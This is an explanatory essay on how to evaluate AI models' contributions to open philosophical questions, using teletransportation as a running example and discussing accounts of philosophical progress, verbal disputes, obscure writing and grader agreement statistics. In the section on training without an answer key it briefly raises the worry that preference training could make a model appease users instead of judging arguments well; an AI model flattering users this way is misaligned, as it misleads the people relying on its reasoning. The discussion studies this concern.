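# How to evaluate AI contributions to open philosophical questions

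## Why can philosophical answers not be marked right or wrong?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it answer questions in ordinary prose. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Philosophers and the public now use them to summarise debates, raise objections, draft whole papers and discuss questions about mind, ethics and metaphysics. This work is harder to evaluate than a model's arithmetic or computer code, because most tests compare a model's answers with answers that people already know to be correct, and nobody has a list of correct answers to the central questions of philosophy. Researchers instead rely on indirect measures: expert opinion, ratings of single arguments, diagrams of which claims support which, changes in what users believe, and grades from other models.

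"Ground truth" means an accepted correct answer against which one can check a response. Mathematics has especially clear ground truth. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Their proof is in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a program checks that it does. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People don't have to read the proof in either form. They only need to check that the statement Lean certified is the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians agree on how to write that statement.

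Even bad writing does little harm under these conditions. In October 2026, OpenAI released 337 results on open mathematical problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found what she read "so horribly written" that nobody could get through it without AI help, but she still thought there was a lot to learn from it (Weinberg 2026, *Those OpenAI Math Results*).

In the teletransportation case, which Derek Parfit made famous in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, a traveller steps into a booth on Earth. A scanner records the state of every cell in the traveller's body, destroying the body in the process, and sends the record to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers stepping into the booth. Has the traveller survived the trip, or died and been replaced by a replica? Philosophers are still split on this question in surveys.

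The two sides agree about what the machine does. Some philosophers hold that a person continues wherever that person's memories, character and plans continue, and conclude that the traveller is now on Mars. Others hold that a person is a particular living organism, and conclude that the traveller died on Earth. Both expect the copy to feel like the traveller, pass any test of memory and insist that the journey went well, so neither interviewing the copy nor building a better scanner would support one view over the other. Parfit thought that whether the copy is "really" the traveller matters much less than people suppose, and that replication is about as good as ordinary survival. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), a paper on a tool for exploring rival positions, describes philosophy as inquiry into questions that observation and experiment alone cannot settle, and this question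 fits that description well.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual. Roughly, they mean a question with two properties:

1. Nobody can realistically get at a ground truth answer, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving the question.
2. People can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

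The word "realistically" matters in this definition because there may well be a fact about what happens to the traveller, even though nobody can look it up. The part about method separates conceptual questions from questions that are merely unanswered. In September 2025, Cooper and colleagues listed the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, as a clear example of a question that is not conceptual, because everyone knew what would settle it. Somebody settled it fourteen months later. Whether a given chemical causes cancer can also stay unknown for decades while scientists agree on the studies that would decide it. The requirement that debate can bring progress excludes pure matters of taste, such as whether coriander is nice.

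### What a checker can settle

Much of philosophy does have ground truth, and teletransportation shows where that ground truth ends. An argument is logically valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. One old argument against the view that the traveller survives starts from the rule that anyone who leaves the machine with an exact copy of the traveller's mind *is* the traveller. If the machine on Mars builds two copies, *a* and *b*, the rule makes each of them identical to the traveller, *t*. Then *a* = *t* and *b* = *t*, so *a* = *b*. But *a* and *b* are two people standing in different corners of the room, so *a* ≠ *b*. The rule leads to a contradiction and must be rejected.

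Lean could check that in a few lines. But a defender of the view can amend the rule so that the copy is the traveller as long as there is only one copy. The amended rule is consistent. The critic objects that a traveller's survival surely cannot depend on whether a technician in the next room presses the button twice. Some philosophers find this principle obvious, while others regard it as a habit of thought from a world without copying machines. The dispute has moved from the logic to a premise that no program can check.

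Cooper and colleagues find the same boundary in the theory of voting. A proof can settle whether a given set of axioms for a voting rule is inconsistent, but which properties a voting rule *should* have is a conceptual question. Some fields have more checkable questions than others. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, lists decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and axiomatic metaphysics (which states theories about what exists as formal axioms) among the most promising fields for AI, partly because they allow verification.

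Readers can also check what an author wrote, up to a point. If a model summarizes Parfit as calling replication as bad as death, anyone with the book can show that the summary is wrong. Harder questions of interpretation, such as what a philosopher must have meant by an imprecise phrase, are closer to conceptual questions.

Formal tools can check whether a philosophical argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but someone still has to decide whether the premises are true and whether the formal sentences mean what the English ones meant. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, presents Pensatura, a prototype AI system that records each argument's premises together with a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalised. This lets a reader see exactly which premise to attack. Cooper and colleagues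 give the question whether a formalisation faithfully represents an intuitive concept as an example of a conceptual question. That question is uncontroversial for the Riemann hypothesis, but it makes up most of the dispute over a sentence like "the traveller survives".

### Different contributions need different tests

Different kinds of AI contributions to a debate need different tests. A summary is the easiest to evaluate, because a grader can check it against the sources for errors and omissions. A distinction is not accurate or inaccurate in that way. Suppose that, in a debate about teleportation, a model points out that "the same person" can mean either someone exactly like the traveller or the very individual who entered the booth. This helps a great deal if the participants had confused the two meanings but adds nothing otherwise, so a grader has to know the state of the debate to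 judge it.

To mark an objection, the grader needs to know exactly which position it attacks. The argument from two copies refutes the simple rule but not the amended rule, so the same paragraph deserves a high mark if it is aimed at the simple rule and a low one if it is aimed at the amended rule. For an argument in favour of a position, the grader can use logic to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but has to judge whether the premises are plausible.

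A counterexample is an objection narrow enough to have its own test. It succeeds against a definition if it describes a case that fits the definition but not the concept, or the concept but not the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had one copy of a language model attack definitions of 20 concepts with counterexamples while another copy repaired them, over thousands of rounds. Human experts and a model acting as judge both rejected many of the counterexamples, but the model judge accepted roughly twice as many as the humans did. Long chains of attack and repair made the definitions wordier but no more accurate, so the number of repairs was not a good measure of progress.

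A full paper mixes all of these, and it also raises the question of whose work the grader is marking. In July 2026 the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected some errors, working with the model as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. If the article is good, it is not obvious how much credit belongs to the model.

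A conversation with a user differs from all of these because its value depends on the person. The same reply about teletransportation might give one reader a way into the problem and leave another with false confidence. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* reports a study in which five students wrote an essay on a philosophical question with ChatGPT's help, explored a map of alternative positions, and then could revise their essays. The researchers asked them how well each essay captured their position and how confident they were in it. Both questions are sensible, but a student could score high on both while holding a badly argued view.

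### Judging without an answer key

The lack of ground truth affects how companies train models as well as how anyone tests them. For mathematics and code, a developer can have a model attempt a problem, check the result automatically, and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. For most other requests, developers use preference training. People, or another model, compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training shifts the model towards responses like the ones they pick. The preferred response need not be right. A rater who reads two answers about teletransportation may choose the one with the stronger argument, the one they already agree with, or the one that sounds more confident, and the training signal is the same in each case. Cooper and colleagues raise the worry that a more capable model could end up with worse philosophical judgement if its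 developer trained it harder to appease users. In their tests of models from 2025 and earlier, however, the more capable ones generally judged arguments better.

Anyone who evaluates philosophy therefore uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality they care about. The profession already relies on several. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) defends two of them as "evidence about evidence": acceptance by a good journal, which shows that several experts judged a paper worthy, and authorship by a human expert. The argument is reasonable for a busy reader deciding what to read. But human authorship is useless for measuring what models contribute, because it ranks every text by a model below the same text by a person.

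A proxy's reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and its validity is how well it tracks the quality it is meant to measure. (This is unrelated to the logical validity of an argument.) An essay's word count is perfectly reliable but almost worthless as a measure of philosophical quality. Low reliability, however, limits validity. If two independent gradings of the same essays correlate at *r*, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, standard test theory implies that a single grading can correlate with true quality at no more than √*r*. If *r* is 0.49, for example, the limit is 0.7. The actual correlation may be far lower, because a shared preference for fluent prose would make graders agree more without making them better judges of argument.

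Graders are often given a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking a text, to make their marks more reliable. The criteria that Cooper and colleagues wrote for criticisms of a position include how central the attacked claim is and how much of the criticism is "dead weight". With a rubric, graders attend to the same things, but whether those are the right things is a philosophical question on which philosophers disagree. Goldstein says his aim is to discover new and important truths. Svensson (2026), in *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* ("Should philosophers use more AI?"), writes that many of the more than 340 comments on his post discussed whether that is the purpose of philosophy. She describes a rival view on which human thinking about ideas is the essence of philosophy, and a true conclusion that no human had thought through would miss the point.

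### Why the question is pressing

These problems have become practical. Philosophy journals have received floods of AI-generated submissions and some AI-written referee reports, according to Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession’s Response to the Use of AI in Research*. People also take moral and personal questions to chatbots, and no referee checks the answers before people act on them. Clay wants to supply "philosophy on demand" for consequential decisions, such as how much authority an AI laboratory should grant a research system that helped design the evaluations used to assess it. That decision depends partly on what counts as justified delegation, for which there is no answer key. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, raises similar questions. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes a widespread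 sense that alignment is partly a philosophical problem, and accepts some versions of that idea while rejecting others.

So far, models have no achievement in philosophy comparable to solving the Riemann hypothesis. Strohmaier, who expects AI to drive much of the discipline's research, conceded in October 2026 that "there are no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems". None seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI's October results include theorems in mathematical logic, which philosophers also study, but those problems have ground truth. In a November post on the forum LessWrong, *Are Frontier Reasoning Models useful on hard-to-verify problems?*, Dagon (2026) asked readers about breakthroughs on philosophical or social questions, having found the models helpful but "not particularly groundbreaking". *AI Philosophy Competition* (Goodsell and Thornley,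 2026) invited essays written primarily by AI for a panel of philosophers to judge. Entries closed on 31 October, and results are due at the end of January.

The lack of a documented case of an AI model settling a large philosophical debate is weak evidence that models are bad at philosophy, because few of these debates have ever been settled by anyone, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Even if a model wrote down the truth about teletransportation tomorrow, nobody could document that it had. People could document more modest contributions, such as a model finding a contradiction in a published theory, or raising an objection that the theory's defenders admit they had not considered and cannot yet answer.

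## What counts as clarifying a debate?

A model that finds a contradiction in a published theory has contributed to the debate, even if the question stays open. Philosophers have long argued about what counts as progress in their subject, and each account suggests a different test of a model's work. Some contributions would fail one test and score highly on another.

### Agreement on the right answer

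In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) measures a field's progress over a period by how much more its members come to agree on the correct answers to its big questions. He uses the questions that were big when the period began, because people tend to stop calling a question big once they agree on it. By this measure, he finds much less progress in philosophy than in the hard sciences. Mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900 and partly solved seven more, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* had led to universal agreement. In a 2009 survey that about 47% of some 2,000 philosophers answered, the leading view fell short of 60% on 23 of the 30 questions. On teletransportation, 36% accepted or leaned towards survival, 31% chose death and 33% gave some other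 answer.

Counting how many philosophers agree after reading a model's argument doesn't show whether the answer they agree on is true. Chalmers notes that philosophers seem to have converged towards atheism, and that theists will count this as regress. Models could make the problem worse. If millions of people ask the same chatbot whether a person would survive teletransportation, and it happens to favour the view that they would, their opinions could converge without anyone having found a better argument.

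Smaller claims are more promising. Philosophers now largely agree, for instance, that knowledge is not simply justified true belief, because of cases like someone reading the correct time off a stopped clock. Chalmers thinks philosophers are especially good at converging on negative theses like this one. Arguments for a positive answer to a big question nearly always have a premise that opponents can deny without giving up much. Arguments against a position usually refute one version of it, and its defenders move to a more sophisticated version. The argument from two copies, for example, refuted the simple rule about survival but not the amended rule.

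That suggests a practical test, which is to check whether the contribution eliminated a version of a view and whether the people who held that version concede the point. Without the second check, a model could score well by refuting positions that nobody has held.

Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, would not count even this. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern campus, where he faints in the physics and biology lectures but understands the metaphysics class and raises his hand to correct some errors. Dietrich thinks modern logic and terminology keep philosophy up to date without moving it forward. His story suggests a harsh test of whether an expert who had missed the last two thousand years would need to learn anything from a contribution before joining the debate. But Aristotle can follow the class because its topics are old, and he may not have a reply to every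 argument he would hear there.

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar uses this difference between topics and problems to argue for optimism. Descartes' argument that mind and matter are distinct relied on identifying matter with extension in space, which he thought he understood completely. Scientists and philosophers later concluded that matter fills space rather than being space, which removed the argument's premise. People still discuss mind and body, but Stoljar thinks they are asking a successor question, much as historians still discuss the fall of Rome but ask different questions about it than their predecessors did.

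Many philosophical problems, on Stoljar's account, consist of three plausible claims that cannot all be true, one of which sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed. People often solve them by giving up or modifying the limit. The dispute over teletransportation fits the pattern quite well:

1. Whether a person on Mars is the traveller depends only on how those two are related, and not on whether anybody else exists.
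2. If the machine builds one copy, that copy is the traveller.
3. If the machine builds two copies, neither of them is the traveller.

Each copy is related to the traveller in the same way whether or not the other exists. So if 1 and 2 are true, 3 is false. A grader can verify the inconsistency with logic and check in the literature that serious people find each claim plausible. A model that produced these three claims for the first time would have shown both sides what their options are.

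*Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously* argues that Stoljar avoids the historical evidence, and that some controversies about the mind are essentially unchanged since the seventeenth century. When a model presents a new question as a better replacement for an old one, evaluators can check whether the old arguments still apply with only the nouns changed. If they do, the question is largely the same.

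Besides solving puzzles of this kind, philosophers want explanations, and Stoljar borrows a list of the qualities of a good explanation from the philosopher David Lewis. Besides being correct, a good explanation is justified, new, specific enough to rule things out, relevant to what the questioner wants to know, and easy to take in, and it corrects earlier mistakes. A grader can assess most of these qualities without knowing the answer to the question, so the list would make a decent first draft of a rubric.

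### Winning over the undecided

Peter van Inwagen judges a single argument by whether it could persuade an audience of ideal reasoners who lean neither way on the question. An ideal advocate presents the argument to them, while an ideal opponent points out every weakness. The argument succeeds if it can bring the audience to believe its conclusion. Van Inwagen considered requiring the advocate to convert the opponent instead, but thought this was too demanding. *Evil and Philosophical Failure* recounts that he doubted any argument for a substantive philosophical conclusion could convert a determined opponent, however rational.

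Van Inwagen suspects that all arguments for positive philosophical theses fail even by the milder standard, since so few have won general assent. Chalmers replies that actual philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreements to show that the arguments fail.

Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly object to van Inwagen's standard. If an argument were as successful as possible, ideal reasoners would presumably have seen its force already, so none would still be undecided about its conclusion and there would be no audience to convert. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends van Inwagen against this objection. In practice, one can avoid the problem by choosing an audience of people who reason well but have not yet encountered the argument.

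Such people exist, so a rough version of the debate is possible. An evaluator could recruit careful readers who are undecided about teletransportation, show them a model's argument, let a capable opponent reply, and see whose views shift. Without the opponent, the experiment would measure only how persuasive the text is. The evaluator would also need to choose the readers carefully, because the 33% who gave "other" answers in the 2009 survey could include people who found the question unclear or thought it had no answer, and neither group is undecided in van Inwagen's sense.

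A bigger difficulty is that the ideal test may be too hard to pass. If van Inwagen is right, every positive argument by a human philosopher fails it, so it cannot be used to compare them. Chalmers describes a more forgiving standard, dialectical power. An argument has dialectical power when its premises have support that does not depend on considerations too close to the conclusion, so that it might well move an undecided observer even though a committed opponent will deny a premise. Arguments can have more or less dialectical power, which allows comparisons, but a distinction that converts nobody still earns no credit under this standard.

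### Understanding, and answers taken on trust

Some philosophers think the goal of philosophy is understanding rather than agreement or even truth. Chalmers values understanding but thinks that aiming only for it is settling for less, since most people take up philosophy looking for answers. The choice of goal matters in practice once a machine can supply conclusions that nobody has worked through.

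In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a draft on how philosophers divide their labour, Ross (2026) describes a long-standing suspicion of philosophical testimony. People happily rely on an expert for the atomic number of gold, but many philosophers think it would be wrong to settle whether God exists in the same way. Ross cites Alison Hills's distinction between transmission, where someone believes a claim just because another person asserts it, and propagation, where the listener comes to see the force of the reasons and could defend the claim alone.

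Suppose a model with a superb record in mathematics produces only the sentence "The traveller survives." This could be very valuable if the aim is truth, provided the model is reliable on questions of this kind. But its record comes from questions with an answer key, and nobody knows how far that record carries over. If the aim is understanding, the sentence is nearly worthless even if true, because a reader who believes it still has no reply to the problem of the two copies.

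But Ross thinks the suspicion of testimony goes too far. Philosophers who share a set of assumptions can sensibly rely on each other's results, as when one theorist of social choice trusts that another has proved a theorem from axioms they both accept. Deferring to a colleague on a big question would be arbitrary when another colleague would say the opposite. By the same reasoning, a user could rely on a competent model's claim about what follows from the amended rule, especially if a proof checker has confirmed it, but not on its bare verdict about survival. Ross's philosophers know which assumptions they share with their colleagues, but a chatbot's user usually doesn't know what assumptions lie behind an answer, so stating them counts strongly in a contribution's favour.

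An evaluator can also test understanding fairly directly, by asking readers about a case that the text did not discuss. Suppose the text explained the problem of the two copies. The evaluator then describes a faulty scanner that records the traveller without destroying the body, so that one person walks out of the booth on Earth while another wakes up on Mars. Readers who understood the text should be able to say what each view implies about this case and which claims it makes harder to defend, but those who only remember the conclusion will struggle.

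### Disagreements about words

Some disputes disappear once the meanings of a word are separated, because the parties disagree only about how to use it. In William James's classic example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it.

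Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a method for finding disputes that are only about words. The parties stop using the suspect word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if reasonable parties who agreed that it was true would then agree on one answer to the original question, and if they agreed that it was false, they would agree on the other. If there is such a sentence, the dispute has substance, and the parties would do better to argue about that sentence. If there is none, the dispute was probably verbal.

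The method works on "survive". Suppose Ada says that the traveller survives and Ben says that the traveller dies. We then ban "survive", "die" and "the same person", and introduce two new words. The traveller *mind-survives* if exactly one person afterwards carries on the traveller's memories, character and plans. The traveller *body-survives* if the organism that entered the booth goes on living. Ada and Ben agree that the traveller mind-survives and does not body-survive. If they also agree about everything else, they were only arguing about which of these should be called "survival".

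They may still disagree about other sentences. Ada might accept, and Ben reject, that "someone about to enter the booth has as much reason to dread the copy's toothache as to dread an ordinary toothache tomorrow". If both also think that such dread makes sense only where the traveller survives, then they were really arguing about whether there is reason for this dread, and they can now discuss that directly. Parfit, for whom replication is about as good as survival, could accept the sentence without concluding that the copy is the traveller. Chalmers stresses that a dispute can be verbal for one pair of people and substantive for another, even when both pairs use the same words. So a model that declares the teletransportation debate "merely verbal" without saying whose debate it means has not made a claim that anyone can check.

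The method fails if a concept is so basic that banning the word leaves no way to state a real disagreement. Chalmers calls such disagreements bedrock disputes, and his candidates for these concepts include "ought", "conscious" and "exist". Personal identity may be another case. In the 2009 survey, 12% of philosophers favoured the view that it is a further fact, over and above facts about bodies and minds. Someone with this view could accept every sentence about organisms, memories and toothaches and still ask, "But will it be *me*?" That question is either bedrock or empty, and the method cannot determine which. Chalmers thinks claims to have reached bedrock are rarely plausible. The wider theory is also disputed. *Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins 2013) identifies problems with existing accounts of what makes a dispute verbal and proposes a new one.

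The method is useful for testing models because it needs no answer key. An evaluator gives the model a record of Ada and Ben's argument and asks for a sentence that states what they disagree about without using the banned words. Ada and Ben can then say whether they disagree about that sentence, and whether settling it would settle their original dispute. The evaluator has to watch for synonyms, since "does the traveller's life continue?" would only reword the banned term.

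### Working definitions

A contribution *clarifies* a debate if competent readers who work through it can then say more accurately what the rival positions claim, where they disagree, or what each side would have to give up to answer the arguments against it. It *obscures* the debate if it leaves them less able to do this, or leaves them believing they can when they can't.

The definitions do not depend on who is right, so people can apply them without settling the philosophical question. They can still judge whether a position is described "accurately" by asking those who hold it, and they can use logic to check which claims conflict. A verdict alone clarifies nothing under these definitions, even if it is true. The word "competent" is included because an excellent paper may confuse a beginner, but applying it requires someone to decide who is competent.

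### How a text obscures

Equivocation means using one word in two senses within an argument. For example, someone might argue that the copy remembers stepping into the booth, and nobody can remember doing something they did not do, so the copy is the person who stepped in. The first premise is uncontroversial if "remember" means having an experience that feels like a memory. The second is plausible only if "remember" means recalling something that one really did. No single sense makes both premises acceptable to someone who doubts the conclusion. Introducing new words exposes this quickly, since writing "seems to remember" in both places makes the second premise false. Without this check, readers would get the impression that memory settles the question.

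False balance is harder to spot because it looks like fairness. Suppose a user asks whether anyone with an exact copy of the traveller's mind must be the traveller, and a model offers three considerations on each side and concludes that philosophers disagree. Every sentence may be true, but the reader never learns that the two-copies argument refutes this idea. Giving each view space in proportion to its support among philosophers would not fix this. In the 2009 survey, 82% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that there is an external world we can know about, and 5% accepted or leaned towards scepticism. An answer about what philosophers believe should reflect those numbers, but an answer about the arguments may reasonably give scepticism half the space, because the sceptic's arguments are hard to rebut. Evaluators should check whether readers can learn from the text which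 objections have good replies.

Some fluent text makes no definite claim. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) took sentences from websites that string impressive words together at random, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked people to rate how profound each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). In the first study, 279 undergraduates gave ten such sentences an average rating of 2.6, and more than a quarter of the students gave an average above 3, or "fairly profound".

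The third study, with 114 participants, added comparisons. Plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention" got an average rating of 1.44, and conventional motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" got 3.05. A mixture of random sentences and vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra got 2.72, only a third of a point less than the quotations. People who did better on a test of reasoning were slightly better at telling the quotations from the mixture (a correlation of 0.23). In the fourth study, with 232 people, the correlation was only 0.10, so good reasoning may not help much in telling them apart.

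The set-up encouraged generous readings, because the instructions invited participants to think about what each statement might mean and the scale had no option for "this means nothing". The participants also weren't philosophers marking arguments. Even so, the results are a reason not to ask ordinary readers how deep a model's answer is. A better check is to ask two readers separately which views a passage conflicts with. If neither can name one, the passage has added nothing to the debate.

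Readers may forgive obscurity even more when they trust the author. Sperber (2010) argues in *The Guru Effect* that people too often judge profound what they have failed to grasp, and that this can lead a whole population to overrate obscure thinkers more and more. In the French version, *L'Effet-Gourou*, Sperber (2009) recalls the Paris of Sartre, Lacan and Derrida, where obscurity inspired respect. A model that has proved famous theorems could easily acquire this kind of authority. But no checker can verify an unreadable argument about personal identity the way one can verify an unreadable proof.

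A definite argument can still be too long or tangled for anyone to find its flaw. Suppose an argument needs 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each of them convincing, and may end up confident in an argument that probably fails. An evaluator can measure this danger by giving some readers the original text and others a version with one step deliberately broken. If the second group doesn't object to that step more often than the first, the text makes errors hard to spot, and its readers' approval is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Some subjects need a long argument, so length is a fault only if a shorter version would have let readers catch more errors.

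### When a clearer view is a less certain one

A reader might be almost sure that the traveller survives replication. Her reason is that she would happily use the booth herself, since someone with her memories and plans would arrive on Mars. A model's response shows her that this reason supports a different claim, that replication is *as good as* survival, which could be true even if the traveller dies. She accepts this and now has no idea whether the traveller survives.

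If survival is the right answer, the model has reduced convergence on the truth, because one more person has stopped believing it. It has achieved nothing by van Inwagen's standard, since it hasn't converted anyone to a position. She might also rate the conversation poorly because it left her confused. But the model has clarified the debate under the working definition. She had been certain because she was treating two claims as one, and she can now say what her reason supports and what further claim she would need to reach her old conclusion.

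It would be a mistake to reward a model just for making a reader less certain. Telling her that the self is an endless negotiation with its own absence could lower her confidence as much as drawing a useful distinction would. An evaluator can tell the two cases apart by asking her what changed her mind. A reader who was moved by a distinction can name the inference she no longer accepts, while one who was moved by vagueness is likely to say only that the question is more complicated than she thought.

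The case is harder if the model gives her ten distinctions instead of one, all true and important. She loses track, and by the evening she can't state even the two main positions. By the definition, the model has so far obscured the debate for her. But a week later, after working through the distinctions, she may understand the debate better than ever. In that case, an evaluator who tested her only on the first evening would underrate the contribution.

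## Do philosophers agree enough to act as graders?

Whether a text clarifies a debate depends on how much it helps competent readers understand that debate, and professional philosophers are the obvious readers to ask. But if two philosophers give the same text very different grades, its grade depends partly on who grades it.

Philosophers can disagree about whether the traveller survives teletransportation and about whether a paper on the subject is good, but only disagreement about the paper's quality is a direct problem for grading. A philosopher who is sure that the traveller dies can still recognise a strong argument for survival, and philosophy teachers regularly give high marks to essays whose conclusions they reject.

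### What philosophers believe

The best evidence on whether philosophers agree about conclusions is the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in October and November 2020. In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to answer at least 50 questions from a list of 100, and 1,785 (23%) finished. The table gives the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

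| Question | Most popular answer | Main rival | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the traveller survive teletransportation? | No (40) | Yes (35) | 25 |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes (52) | No (32) | 16 |
| What is the right view of free will? | It is compatible with determinism (59) | We have it, and determinism is false (19) | 23 |
| May you push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will kill five? | No (56) | Yes (22) | 22 |

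Support was split even more evenly among the three main families of ethical theory. Virtue ethics got 37%, deontology 32% and consequentialism 31%, and some respondents chose more than one. Two randomly chosen respondents to the teletransportation question would have only about a 28% chance of both answering "survival" or both answering "death".

Philosophers agree much more on some questions. In 2020, 82% denied that any AI system of the time was conscious, and 82% thought first-trimester abortion was permissible in ordinary circumstances. The textbook example of convergence is the rejection of the view that knowledge is justified true belief, but 24% still accepted or leaned towards that view.

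Philosophers don't seem to change their minds much either. Among people who took both surveys, most answers shifted by a net of less than two percentage points. So an evaluator can't expect a few more years of thought to end the graders' split on teletransportation.

Bourget and Chalmers's survey also asked about the aims and methods of philosophy, which bear more directly on grading. As the most important aim, 56% of respondents chose understanding and 42% chose truth or knowledge (again, some chose both). Half counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29% rejected it. A grader who distrusts intuitions may mark down the objection that survival can't depend on a second copy without finding any flaw in its logic.

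An evaluator can check whether graders' opinions about a question affect their marks. For example, graders could write down whether they think a person survives teletransportation, then mark papers on both sides. If papers get higher marks from graders who share their conclusion than from graders who don't, the difference is an estimate of how much agreement raises a mark.

### Correcting agreement for chance

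Suppose two referees read the same 100 papers. Each accepts 30, and they give the same verdict on 70. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two referees who each accepted 30 papers at random would be expected to give the same verdict on about 58.

If the verdicts were independent, both referees would accept a given paper with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both would reject it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. So the expected agreement is 0.58. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for chance, takes the agreement beyond this level and divides it by the most there could have been:

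κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ = (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The full table of verdicts makes it clear why the figure is so low:

| | Referee B accepts | Referee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Referee A accepts** | 15 | 15 |
| **Referee A rejects** | 15 | 55 |

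Most of the agreement is about which papers to reject. Of the 30 papers that referee A would accept, referee B would reject half. Correcting for chance agreement matters even more at selective journals, because two referees who each accepted a random tenth of submissions would agree on 82% of them, with a kappa of 0.

People often call kappas between 0.21 and 0.40 "fair" and those between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". The statisticians who proposed these labels described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary", as Löwe (2022) points out in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*. Kappa also doesn't show why graders agree. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update*, an analysis of research evaluations, notes that two evaluators may give matching scores because they have similar prejudices or misread the paper in the same way.

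### How often referees agree

There is little data on how often referees in philosophy agree. Lee and Schunn (2011) noted in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* that the large literature on peer review had left philosophy out. They wrote to the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, and about 63% of those who answered said they sometimes decided on the basis of a single review, which provides no data on agreement.

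Lee and Schunn also studied 423 reviews of philosophy and psychology papers submitted to a 2007 cognitive science conference, but they measured tone. Inflammatory criticism appeared in 13% of the philosophy reviews and 7% of the psychology reviews, although the two groups had similar amounts of negative content overall. The paper's reliability figure of over 90% measures agreement between the two people who coded the reviews' tone, not agreement among reviewers about the papers.

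Anything like a kappa has to come from other fields. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17, lower than in the worked example. For grant applications, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a correlation between single reviewers of only 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences and 0.19 in the sciences, although it also mentions two studies that found much more agreement. *Severità di giudizio* ("Severity of judgement"), an article about the sociology results of Italy's 2004 to 2010 national research assessment, reports that referees lacked consensus in all the social sciences and humanities.

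Essay marking has similar problems. In 2018 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, estimated the probability that a candidate got the grade a senior examiner would have given. It was 96% for one mathematics qualification, but only 52% for one in English language and literature. Those markers had training and a detailed mark scheme, which most referees lack.

Reviewers in theoretical physics don't agree much either, so the lack of an answer key may not be the only reason graders of literature essays disagree. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* reports agreement between different reviewers of 0.40 for rigour and 0.39 for significance. A single reviewer's scores for significance and originality were more alike, with a correlation of 0.63. The reviewers may partly have been forming one overall impression and recording it under several headings, and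 a philosophy rubric with separate marks for originality and importance could easily have the same problem.

Suppose a single philosopher's marks are about as reliable as those grant reviews, with a correlation of 0.21 between one grader and another. By the square-root limit, one grader's marks can then correlate with true quality at no more than about 0.46. Averaging over more graders helps. If *r* is the correlation between single graders, the average of *k* graders has reliability

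*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.21, the average of two graders' scores has a reliability of 0.35. Five graders raise it to 0.57, and it takes about 15 to reach 0.80. Recruiting 15 philosophers per essay is hard, but an evaluator who only wants to compare two models can spread the graders over many essays. Averaging also reduces only the errors that graders make independently, so if all 15 dislike a certain style of argument, the average score will still be biased against it.

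### Is low agreement always bad?

Some philosophers of science think people worry too much about low agreement between reviewers. Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that it may reflect reasonable differences over how to interpret and apply shared criteria. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat*, thinks critics of peer review have put too much emphasis on agreement.

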